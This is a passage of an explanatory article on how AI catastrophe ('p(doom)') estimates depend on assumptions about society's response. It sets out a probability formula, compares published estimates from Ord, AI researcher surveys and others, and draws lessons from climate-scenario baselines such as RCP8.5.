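# Combining estimates of AI catastrophe that assume different societal responses

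## What a catastrophe estimate assumes about society's response

An AI catastrophe estimate is the probability that artificial intelligence will do humanity some vast and usually permanent harm within a stated period. Philosophers, forecasters, AI researchers and heads of AI companies have offered such estimates, often called p(doom). There is no record of past AI catastrophes to compute them from, so each estimate is a judgment. That judgment is partly about how society will respond, including whether governments will pass laws as the danger grows, whether companies will hold a system back, and whether researchers will learn in time to make systems safe. Someone who counts on these responses will give a lower estimate than someone who leaves them out, even if the two agree about the technology.

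In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. The largest single risk is unaligned AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with human values, at about 1 in 10. Of the other risks he names, engineered pandemics come next at 1 in 30, and he gives nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each.

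These figures already allow for humanity's response. Ord writes in the book that they "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together". He notes that people who estimate future risks often assume business as usual, with concern and resources staying at today's levels. His own numbers would have been substantially higher on that assumption, and he thought they would have overstated the chance that a catastrophe actually happens. He compares humanity's situation to heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one before the trigger is pulled, and thinks there might just be time to remove the other.

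If the risk is pictured as a revolver with six chambers, Ord's estimate is two loaded chambers if people carry on mostly ignoring the risks, compared with one in his headline figure. He confirmed the larger number in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he gave about one in three this century as his best guess. He also wondered aloud whether one in three should be the headline figure, since a really serious effort could remove nearly all of that risk.

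Both numbers cover all existential risks together, and Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Doubling his 10% for AI to get 20% would be the reader's inference, although he did name AI and engineered pandemics as the places where he expects people to react. The same interview includes a different 20% for AI, which is the chance that humanity loses control of its future if something more intelligent than humanity arrives this century. Ord combined that with a 50% chance of such an arrival to get his 10%.

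### The four quantities and the formula

From here on, "response" means whatever governments, companies and researchers do to reduce AI risk beyond what a stated baseline includes. This definition leads to four probabilities.

The business-as-usual estimate, written a, is the probability of catastrophe if no further response occurs. Ord's 1 in 3 is of this kind, though he admitted that business as usual is hard to define. The with-response estimate, written b, is the probability of catastrophe if a specified response occurs. The response must be specified because a licensing law and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would leave very different amounts of risk. The response probability, r, is the chance that the specified response occurs. The all-in estimate, p, is the probability of catastrophe with the chance of a response averaged in. Ord's 1 in 6 is an all-in estimate, and he defended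 the choice to Wiblin and Koehler by saying that this is "just what a probability normally means".

The four fit together by a standard rule of probability. Either the specified response happens or it doesn't, and a catastrophe can follow in both cases. The chance that no response comes and catastrophe follows is (1 − r) × a. The chance that the response comes and catastrophe follows anyway is r × b. No future belongs to both cases, so the chances add:

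p = (1 − r)a + rb

The all-in estimate is an average of the business-as-usual and with-response estimates, each weighted by how likely its assumption is to come true. It therefore lies between them, and it equals the business-as-usual estimate only if the response is certain not to happen or would achieve nothing.

One commenter on the forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* complained that the number is not conditional on anything people do about AI risk, and so encourages fatalism, as if it were a constant of physics. Under the formula, though, an all-in estimate does include society's response. The problem is that it doesn't show the response separately, so a reader who sees only p cannot tell how much of the reassurance comes from the technology and how much from an expectation that people will act to reduce the risk.

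### A running example

Suppose an analyst believes that AI will cause an existential catastrophe with probability 30% if society does nothing more, that a particular package of laws and safety work would cut this to 5%, and that the package has a 60% chance of happening. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

In 600 of 1,000 imagined futures, the response happens, and 5% of those 600, or 30, end in catastrophe. In the other 400 it does not happen, and 30% of those, or 120, end in catastrophe. The total is 150 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, so p = 15%.

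Two further quantities save work later. Effectiveness, written e, is the share of business-as-usual risk that the response removes: e = 1 − b/a. Here the response removes 25 of 30 percentage points, which is 5/6. Since b is then the same thing as a(1 − e), it can be replaced in the formula:

p = (1 − r)a + ra(1 − e) = a(1 − re)

The all-in estimate is the business-as-usual estimate multiplied by 1 − re, the response discount. In the example, re is 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5, so the discount is also 0.5, and the business-as-usual estimate of 30% becomes an all-in estimate of 15%.

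| Quantity | Symbol | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Business-as-usual estimate | a | 30% |
| With-response estimate | b | 5% |
| Response probability | r | 60% |
| All-in estimate | p | 15% |
| Effectiveness | e = 1 − b/a | 5/6 |
| Response discount | 1 − re | 0.5 |

Ord's two totals, one in six and one in three, have the same ratio, so his implied discount is also 0.5. But a and p determine only the product re, and many pairs of beliefs give a product of one half. Ord might be sure of a response that removes half the risk, or he might think there is a 50% chance of a response that removes all of it, or a 60% chance of one that removes five sixths. His picture of the gun, with one bullet probably coming out and the other just possibly, sounds like a mixture of partial and complete responses, which a model with a single yes-or-no response can only approximate.

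### Two numbers from the same beliefs

Suppose the analyst in the example has a colleague who agrees with her about how dangerous the technology is, how well the package would work, and how likely it is to happen. A journalist asks her how likely a catastrophe is if the world carries on as it is, and she answers 30%. Another journalist asks the colleague how likely an AI catastrophe is, and he answers 15%. They answered different questions, so neither has any reason to change their mind on hearing the other, even though in print she looks like a pessimist and he looks like a moderate. Averaging their answers would not answer either question.

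Leaving out a helpful response always pushes an estimate up, whereas a rough guess may miss in either direction. Asking more people the same question won't correct that upward bias. The bias matters even though the gap between 30% and 15% is within Ord's margin of error. Ord writes in the caption to his table, which MichaelA quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, that each figure could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, and MichaelA thought even that sounded too confident.

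The same ambiguity affects changes in an estimate over time. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord used climate change to distinguish two reasons why a risk estimate might fall. People reduced the risk by lowering emissions below what business as usual would have produced. Scientists also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate reacts to carbon, which means that some of the worst cases had been less likely all along. Similarly, an all-in estimate can drop because a response has arrived or become more likely, or because a itself turned out to be smaller. It can also stay the same while its components change. Ord's figure for AI had not moved far from 1 in 10 in the four years since the book, but he described companies racing each other harder and governments paying far more attention, with no clear direction overall.

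### The assumption that the response ignores the danger

The running example makes one simplification that deserves suspicion. It treats the response as equally likely whether or not AI is in fact dangerous.

Suppose the 1,000 futures differ in whether AI is dangerous, and nobody yet knows which kind we are in. In 500 of them, AI is dangerous and causes a catastrophe 60% of the time without a response and 10% of the time with one. In the other 500, it is harmless whatever anyone does. The average across all 1,000 is still 30% without a response and 5% with one. If society responds in 60% of each half, p is still 15%.

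But suppose the danger is visible and people react to it, responding in 90% of the dangerous futures and only 30% of the harmless ones. The overall chance of a response is still 60%. Catastrophe then occurs in 30 of the 50 dangerous futures without a response and 45 of the 450 with one. That is 75 in 1,000 futures, which halves the all-in estimate to 7.5%. If the danger instead stays hidden until late, and people respond in 30% of the dangerous futures and 90% of the harmless ones, the estimate rises to 22.5%.

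The formula still holds if a is the rate of catastrophe among futures where society does not respond. When people respond to visible danger, most of those futures are harmless, and the rate is only 7.5%. The analyst's 30% can't be used for a in that case, because it estimates how likely catastrophe would be if society held back regardless of the danger. The two rates are equal when the response is independent of the danger, which is why the example assumes independence.

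Ord himself does not believe in this independence. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he expects near misses and signs "impossible to ignore" as the technologies mature, and that if the risks are large at all, that will become more obvious and people will react. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he similarly argued that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the threat visible. If he is right, the running example overstates the all-in risk.

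Ord has also given reasons to doubt that society will respond reliably to danger. States built nuclear weapons despite the obvious danger, and some planners counted mutual destruction as an advantage. The arguments about AI risk may never become conclusive, in which case the people who go ahead will tend to be those who happen to think the risk is small. Covid also went worse than Ord had expected. He had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would pull humanity together, but he conceded in *The Precipice Revisited* that the unity lasted only a few months before politics took over, and that spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointing. If society responds to danger loosely and late, the true figure would be closer to the example's 15% than to the alert world's 7.5%, though no one knows how close.

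### Differences that the formula does not touch

Two estimates that assume the same societal response may still not be comparable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists safeguards and institutions among the assumptions on which estimates can differ, and also calls for a clear time horizon and definition of the endpoint. Differences in time horizon or endpoint need to be corrected for separately.

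Estimates can also differ in their time horizon. *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that the phrase can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after human-level AI or superintelligence arrives, if it arrives. Ord's 20% assumes that the technology arrives this century, and he multiplies it by the 50% chance of that happening to get his 10%. The response discount plays no part in this calculation. Ord also, unusually, dates a catastrophe from the moment humanity's potential is lost, which could come well before anybody dies.

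Definitions can also change when an estimate is repeated. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but his estimate covered a wider class of outcomes over a full hundred years. Narrower wording may appeal partly because it is easier to work with. Jhrosenberg, who was helping to write forecasting questions, recalls wanting to stay close to Ord's definition but struggling to find satisfactory rules for deciding whether "destruction of humanity's longterm potential" had occurred. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) surveys several, including some based on lost expected value instead of lost potential.

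For AI, the probability of existential catastrophe could be much higher than the probability of extinction. Ord said in the 2020 interview that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk, since a system that had gone badly wrong might still have reasons to keep people alive, though with a drastically curtailed future. Converting his 1 in 10 into a probability of extinction would require an estimate of how often losing control of AI leads to everyone's death. Adjusting for laws or safety work would not provide that estimate.

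## Which response published estimates assume

Published estimates of AI catastrophe rarely have a label such as "business-as-usual" or "all-in", so a reader has to check the survey question or the original statement to find out which kind an estimate is. Some people state that their estimate accounts for society's response, that it leaves the response out, or that it leaves out only part of it, such as the work of one community. Most give no indication.

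### Estimates that openly include the response

Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI explicitly takes society's response into account. Unusually, he also gave a business-as-usual estimate, which was 1 in 3 for all existential risks together. A software engineer who goes by the name 15 gave a more confident estimate in a September 2026 post on X, putting the chance that AI makes humans extinct by 2100 at under 1%, "because I expect humanity will always find ways to intervene".

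These two all-in figures are at least a factor of ten apart. Some of the gap may come from the endpoint, since the estimate in 15 is for extinction and Ord's is for something broader. But even if both used the same endpoint, the gap would not show a disagreement about the technology. Suppose the business-as-usual estimate in 15 were 30%, the same as the analyst's in the running example. A response discount of 1/30 would bring that down to 1%. The response would have to be almost certain and almost completely effective, which is roughly what "always" implies.

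### One survey question, with and without an assumption

The most widely quoted survey figures come from a question that does not specify how society responds to AI. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One version of the question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question sets no deadline and does not mention laws, safety work or restraint.

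Taken literally, the extinction question calls for an all-in estimate, because it attaches no condition. It is harder to know whether respondents took it literally. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that scientific activity "continues without major negative disruption" when answering a different question, about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who carried that assumption over to the extinction question would have ruled out a moratorium on AI research. In the same survey, 70% of respondents to another question wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it has now, but this doesn't show that they expected society to do so.

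In March 2026, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reused the extinction question at a public talk and added one sentence: "Assume that companies developing AI technology proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention." Soares was presenting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports results for the 89 of about 180 attendees whose answers before and after the event could be matched. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, coded as 50%, and the mean was 50.5%. By the end of the event, about an hour later, the median had risen to 70%.

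The added sentence makes the question close to a business-as-usual one, though it excludes only "external" intervention. Companies could still do safety work or voluntarily hold back a system. A respondent who trusted them to do so could give a low estimate without violating the assumption.

The audience's median before the talk was ten times the researchers' median. Even if the added sentence explained the whole gap, the estimate of how much risk people expect society to remove would depend on the choice of average. The medians would imply a response discount of 0.1 (5% divided by 50%), meaning that people expect the response to remove 90% of the risk. The means would imply a discount of 0.32 (16.2% divided by 50.5%), or a 68% reduction.

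Much of the gap has better explanations. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and most of them were not AI researchers. Their answers to another question in the same survey suggest how much this may matter. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the unchanged wording of a well-known 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% agreed. In a 2023 poll of American voters with the same wording, 70% agreed, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates about 40% did. The question contained no added assumption that could explain the difference. Either this audience was unusually worried, or people in general had become more worried by 2026.

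The surveys' dates are a separate difficulty for the extinction question too, because the surveys were more than two years apart and AI improved a great deal in between. Someone who answered 5% in 2023 might have given a higher number to exactly the same question in 2026.

The answer format also changed, from one where researchers could type in any number to one where the audience chose among seven ranges with verbal labels. The researchers' median of 5% falls on the boundary between the two lowest ranges, which Kestin and Soares coded as 2.5% and 12.5%. The coding alone could not explain the difference between 5% and 50%, but people who are unsure may favour a middle option labelled "roughly a coin flip".

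Small changes of wording can also produce logically inconsistent estimates. Grace and colleagues asked 661 other researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is a narrower event than harm from AI advances in general, so its probability should be no higher, but the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. Grace and colleagues also cite Karger and colleagues, who found in 2023 that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

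Kestin and Soares list the added sentence as one of several likely reasons for the gap, along with self-selection, the different populations, the answer format and the date. Their data cannot separate these factors. To isolate the sentence's effect, a researcher would have to show it to a random half of one group, much as Grace and colleagues gave different wordings to random subsets of respondents.

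### Leaving out the work of one community

An estimate can also exclude one community's efforts while counting on everyone else's. In the best-known case, AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, in August 2019. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asks him how likely things are to turn out well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research" or something similar. Shah says it feels like 80 to 90%. He leans towards 90%, which implies a 10% chance of things going badly, but protests that nobody can predict the future.

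The summary above the transcript is more exact, giving a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause human extinction by working against humans, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many of them work on AI risk for that reason. The forum post that announced the interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, shortened this to AI systems being safe "without additional intervention", which could easily suggest that nobody would do anything more.

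Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, compared the three wordings and complained that they describe different risks. Shah replied that the wording about longtermists was the best. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, because at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

The wording matters because Shah was relying heavily on how other people would respond. His main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually, so early failures would be small enough to survive and AI researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching over it. He also expected the institutions building AI to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His 10% therefore already includes much of society's response, and using it as a business-as-usual estimate would treat the caution he relies on as absent.

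Another of his answers suggests how much he relies on it. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he guessed the chance of doom would be about 70%, perhaps more. Nobody would have time to correct anything in that case. He was even less sure of this number than of the others, and a sudden jump would change more than the time available, so the difference between 70% and 10% is only a rough guide to how much he expects ordinary correction to reduce the risk.

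The figure has two other limits, both unrelated to the response. A note in the transcript restricts it to risk from AI systems that pursue goals other than humanity's own, so it excludes other existential risks from AI. It also reflects Shah's view before he took other researchers' opinions into account.

### Estimates that state no assumption

The forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 are dated, since participants finished a month before the release of ChatGPT, but their written reasons still show how some people interpret a question that states no assumption about society's response. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts in various fields. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global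 population below 5,000" by certain dates. For 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Many forecasters tried to predict society's response as part of their forecasts. On one team, the optimists mostly thought that regulation would develop if AI became a risk, while the pessimists doubted that regulation was possible. A member of another team imagined that the countries where most AI researchers want to live would pass laws to steer research in safer directions. Some forecasters expected the growing interest in AI safety to produce breakthroughs, and one team warned in its summary that people tend to underestimate "defense" in such uncertain situations. Others replied that safety research was falling behind, or that people would dismiss the threat because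 it sounds strange.

These people disagreed about r and e in the formula, and their answers reflect that disagreement, as all-in estimates must. The tournament's medians are therefore probably closer to p than to a, but they do not show how much of the gap between superforecasters and experts comes from different expectations about the response. A follow-up survey asked for estimates conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070. Under that condition, the superforecasters who took part raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Those answers could reflect any response that the forecasters expected the technology to provoke.

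A public statement usually gives fewer clues about which response it assumes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, publicly agreed and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That sentence, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and in Fortune (2026), contains no condition. Hubinger then said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

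Hubinger's estimate is for what will happen "within the next decade", so it reads most naturally as a forecast, and therefore as an all-in estimate. The forecast would then be so high partly because there is no plan yet and Hubinger doubts that a solution will come in time. But the remark would also fit a business-as-usual estimate, in which the risk is more than 10% unless somebody finds a plan. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) leans towards this second reading. Its summary gives the risk as 10% "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in the sentence Axios and Fortune quote.

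The summary also reports Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10%. If that were a business-as-usual figure, applying the running example's discount of 0.5 would give an all-in estimate of 5%. Hubinger's sentence, read as a forecast, puts the all-in estimate above 10%.

### Lists of p(doom) figures

Journalists and websites often gather such statements into lists. The day after Hubinger's remark, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, listed figures of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had given his on CNN in August. The list also includes a comment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner explains that "doom" means extinction to some people and a loss of control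 to others, but doesn't give the response assumed for any of these numbers. The article also has a chart from a 2026 Delphi study, a survey that questions experts in several rounds, and the chart's label does give a baseline, "the current business path". A reader could easily compare the chart with the list without noticing this difference.

In a 2024 discussion with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Hinton put his own impression of the risk above 50%, but gave 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. Shah's 10% does not include that adjustment.

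More careful lists can also omit the response an estimate assumes. Hadshar and the institute list the tournament's results with Ord's 10%, the 5% that philosopher Joe Carlsmith derived from a chain of premises, and several other estimates. They explain in footnotes that Ord uses a broader definition and a later deadline, but not that he allows for a response. They also give James Fodor's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI as 0.0005%, whereas a database Michael Aird compiled in 2020 lists it as 0.05%. The most likely explanation is that someone copied a probability of 0.0005 and added a percent sign.

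Lists of estimates can influence later estimates too. A commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out that the tournament's background material on AI included seven earlier forecasts, including Ord's 1 in 10 and four of exactly 5%. The commenter suspected that the experts had anchored on these numbers. If they did, an estimate that assumed one societal response may have influenced experts who were assuming a different one.

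The table below adds the column that most lists leave out.

| Source | Date | Number | Horizon | Event | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | 1 in 10 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Included |
| 15, post on X | Sept 2026 | Under 1% | By 2100 | Human extinction from AI | Included |
| Ord, interview | 2020 | About 1 in 3 | This century | Any existential catastrophe | Excluded |
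| Kestin and Soares, before the talk | March 2026 | Median 50% | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Outside intervention excluded; companies' own efforts not mentioned |
| Shah, interview with AI Impacts | Aug 2019 | About 10% | None | Extinction from AI with goals of its own | Additional work by longtermists excluded; other people's included |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated |
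| 2022 tournament, in Hadshar | Oct 2022 | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts) | By 2100 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Not stated; many forecasters included it |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Sept 2026 | Over 10% | Ten years | AI kills all humans | Not stated |
| Hinton, in Scribner | Aug 2026 | 10–20% | None given | "Doom", not defined | Not stated |

### A database that sorts by condition

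Aird (2020), who also wrote the commentary on Ord's estimates under the name MichaelA, compiled a database of dozens of estimates for existential risks of all kinds. He put what he took to be unconditional estimates on one sheet and conditional ones on another, and warned that it is often hard to be sure what conditions someone has assumed.

Shah's estimate is 10% on the conditional sheet and about 5% on the unconditional one. He reached the lower figure by supposing that action from longtermists could halve the risk. Later in 2020 he became more worried about sudden advances, and Aird's notes give the updated figures as about 15% and 9%, which moves the implied response discount from 0.5 to 0.6. Ord's totals also imply a discount of 0.5, but his covers extra effort by everybody, not only by longtermists as Shah's does.

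Without the two sheets, a reader might take Shah's 10% and 5% for a change of mind. But the word "conditional" can refer to any kind of condition. Of the second sheet's four entries on AI, only Shah's 10% depends on what people do about the risk, so the other three are not business-as-usual estimates. Shah's 70% assumes a sudden jump in AI, Ord's 20% assumes that something more intelligent than humanity arrives, and an 18% from a 2016 expert survey assumes that machines reach human level.

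The unconditional sheet also has doubtful cases, including a median of 5% from an earlier survey of AI researchers for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, they told respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point. If respondents to the earlier survey received the same instruction, their 5% belongs on the conditional sheet with the 18%.

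Aird's sheet records the AI researcher Paul Christiano's guess that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. It also records his guess that "really nailing" some portion of safety work could improve that value by 5 percentage points. The entries do not specify how much safety work the 10% already assumes, so doing the work well might bring the loss down to 5%, or part of that gain might already be in the 10%. Christiano called the numbers "very made up".

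Even Shah's condition is unclear. Aird words it as no "additional intervention by longtermists", then adds that it might mean no intervention from them at all. Longtermists were already doing AI safety research in 2019, so the 10% applies either to a world in which they carry on as they were or, if the condition rules out all of their work, to one with less safety research than was already being done.

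## What "business as usual" holds fixed

"Business as usual" is even vaguer than Shah's condition about longtermists, because it covers everyone. An analyst who gives 30% for a world with no further response has to decide what continues in that world. Safety teams could stay the same size or keep growing. Bills now before a parliament could lapse or pass. People could react to an AI accident or ignore it. Each choice changes a, the business-as-usual estimate, and a phrase like "the current business path", from the 2026 Delphi study, doesn't by itself specify which choices to make.

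### Four readings

| Reading | What continues in the AI baseline | What counts as further response |
|---|---|---|
| Effort frozen at today's level | Today's safety researchers, budgets and tests | Any growth in these, and any new law |
| Current laws only | Laws already passed, including parts that take effect later | Bills, announced plans, later legislation |
| Current trends continue | Safety work and lawmaking at their recent pace | Anything faster than the trend, such as a moratorium |
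| No reaction to warning events | Whatever people would have done anyway | Laws, pauses or research that an accident or near miss provokes |

Ord describes business as usual as concern and resources staying at today's levels, which fits the first row. That row could still hold fixed either the amount of safety effort or its share of all AI effort. If spending on AI grows tenfold while the number of safety researchers stays the same, the amount is unchanged but the share falls by 90%.

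Current laws are easier to specify than voluntary measures, since laws have texts and dates. Two people can agree on every law in force and still disagree about whether to assume a company will keep its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The last row can combine with any of the others, and for some people it matters most. Most of Shah's optimism, for example, depends on AI researchers reacting to early failures.

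The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes long-range projections of the world's energy use, has separate scenarios for several of these readings. IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) defines a Current Policies Scenario, limited to policies firmly in place as of August 2026, and a Stated Policies Scenario, which adds official plans and lets time-limited policies continue at a similar pace of change. IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) illustrates the difference with Japanese cars. Japan's efficiency standards lower the fuel use of new cars from 5 litres per 100 km in 2016 to about 4 in 2030. After that, it stays at 4 litres under current policies but falls to about 3 by 2050 under stated policies. Either scenario could be called business as usual, since one keeps the standard constant and the other continues the improvement.

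Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* reports that the IEA's 2025 outlook has 2.9°C of warming under current policies and 2.5°C under stated policies. The IEA warns against calling the current-policies scenario business as usual. It argues that where new technologies are already spreading, business as usual would mean that they keep spreading, but the scenario has them spread more slowly than in recent years. Similarly, an AI baseline that freezes effort could contain a sharp break from the trend if safety research had been growing quickly until the freeze.

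In 2026, the IEA added an Additional Response Case, which projects what would happen if governments turned their statements about that year's Middle East conflict into policy. But the current-policies scenario already included some of the reaction, because consumers had changed their purchases of electric cars and rooftop solar before any legislature could act. Customers and companies would probably also react to an AI accident before legislatures do, so a baseline of current laws would still include some of the reaction.

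### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate researchers argued for years over which future to call "business as usual". They sort emissions scenarios into baselines, where nobody makes further efforts against climate change, and mitigation scenarios, where people do. In IPCC (2014), the United Nations' climate panel calls baselines "counterfactual constructions" that include policies already in force, legislated or planned. But in the glossary it also treats "baseline scenario" and "no policy scenario" as interchangeable, although a world that keeps its climate laws would emit less than one that never had any.

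A later IPCC definition of business as usual, reprinted in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* (2023), assumes that there are no additional policies and that social and economic development follows recent trends. The AI equivalent would assume that laws stay the same while the technology keeps improving, which is probably what many people have in mind.

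RCP8.5 was one of the baselines, a pathway in which greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. Carbon dioxide emissions triple and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026), recount that researchers picked it from around the 90th percentile of the available baselines to represent a worst case. The percentile is a poor guide to probability because nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely, as *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out. Many people nevertheless called RCP8.5 business as usual and took it for the likely result of doing nothing.

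People could easily make the same mistake with AI. The quantity *a* is an average over all the futures without a response, including those in which AI turns out to be fairly safe anyway. A person who hears "suppose nobody responds" may instead describe the worst of those futures.

In January 2020, Hausfather and Peters published a commentary in *Nature* asking people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. In one reply, *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, Mann (2020) objected that projections of about 3°C left out feedbacks in which warming itself releases more carbon. He thought it very difficult to rule out warming of more than 4°C under business-as-usual policies. His objection is about how the climate reacts rather than the label, so two people who assume identical policies can still disagree about it.

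*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended the pathway because its cumulative emissions were within 1% of the world's actual total from 2005 to 2020. The paper also found it the best match for emissions out to 2050 under current and stated policies. According to TABLE's summary, the paper compared the pathway with both "business as usual", meaning policies already in place, and "business as intended", which adds announced policies. But a close match over 15 years is weak evidence for a pathway whose defining feature is how much coal people burn by the end of the century.

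Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think it mattered much. His reason, given in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026), is that a climate model responds to emissions, whatever assumptions about society lie behind them. This is a fair point about climate models, but people who estimate AI risk have no agreed quantity like emissions linking what society does to what happens to it. They judge both at once, and the wording of the question may be the only record of what they assumed.

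The choice of baseline also affects how much credit a response gets. Preliminary calculations put warming at 2.8°C by 2100 under the policies of 2025. That is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues prefer to start from the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, which leaves an improvement of about 0.7°C from policy and technology together. They add that nobody can know the true baseline. In the formula, overestimating a also raises e, so a response can look much more effective than it is.

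By 2026, both sides largely agreed that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "a reasonable criticism". Roger Pielke Jr., a persistent critic of the pathway, complains in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that the misuse grew because nobody corrected it early.

### Why a baseline needs a date

The scenarios for the next IPCC report no longer include a world without climate policy. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) now consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. Their Medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place. They warn against treating their High scenario, in which governments roll policies back, as business as usual. *The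 CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives warming in 2100 as 2.9°C for Medium and 3.3°C for High.

According to Hausfather and colleagues, the High scenario is roughly in the middle of the baselines from the late 2010s. Governments would now have to undo what they have done to reach a future that once required only inaction. Hausfather and colleagues also cite Climate Action Tracker, which projects warming from government policies. Its "policies and action" figure fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026 because the policies covered by that label changed.

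The baseline for AI also changes over time. Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Both came after Ord published *The Precipice* in 2020, so they are further responses relative to a 2020 baseline but part of business as usual relative to a 2026 one.

Suppose the analyst in the running example gave her 30% in 2020, and governments and companies had adopted the whole package by 2026. Her business-as-usual estimate would now be 5%, even if her view of the technology hadn't changed. Anyone who found the two figures in an undated list would think it had. A cut-off date like the IEA's would prevent this, but it would need frequent updating, and Schmidt complains that climate researchers take about a decade to update their pathways.

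The High scenario also shows that baselines can get worse. Governments can repeal AI laws and companies can abandon safety commitments, so a business-as-usual estimate is not an upper limit. Someone who expects backsliding could reasonably give an all-in estimate above her own business-as-usual estimate, a. The formula cannot produce that result with a single helpful response, because it only allows for society doing more than business as usual.

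Publishing an estimate can change what people do. In the comments under Schmidt's post, Thomas Fuller, a critic of RCP8.5, proposed a toast to the scenario for alerting people in time to start the policies that helped make it obsolete. All-in estimates are especially sensitive to this effect. If the analyst publishes her 15% and the alarm raises the chance of the package from 60% to 80%, the risk falls to 10%. If legislators find 15% reassuring and the chance drops to 40%, the risk rises to 20%. Her estimates of 30% without the package and 5% with it remain correct in both cases, because each specifies whether the package happens.

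### Observing no response and imposing none

"The risk if nobody responds" can refer to two different probabilities. One is the risk a person should expect after observing that nobody has responded. The other is the risk if something prevented everybody from responding, however dangerous AI turned out to be.

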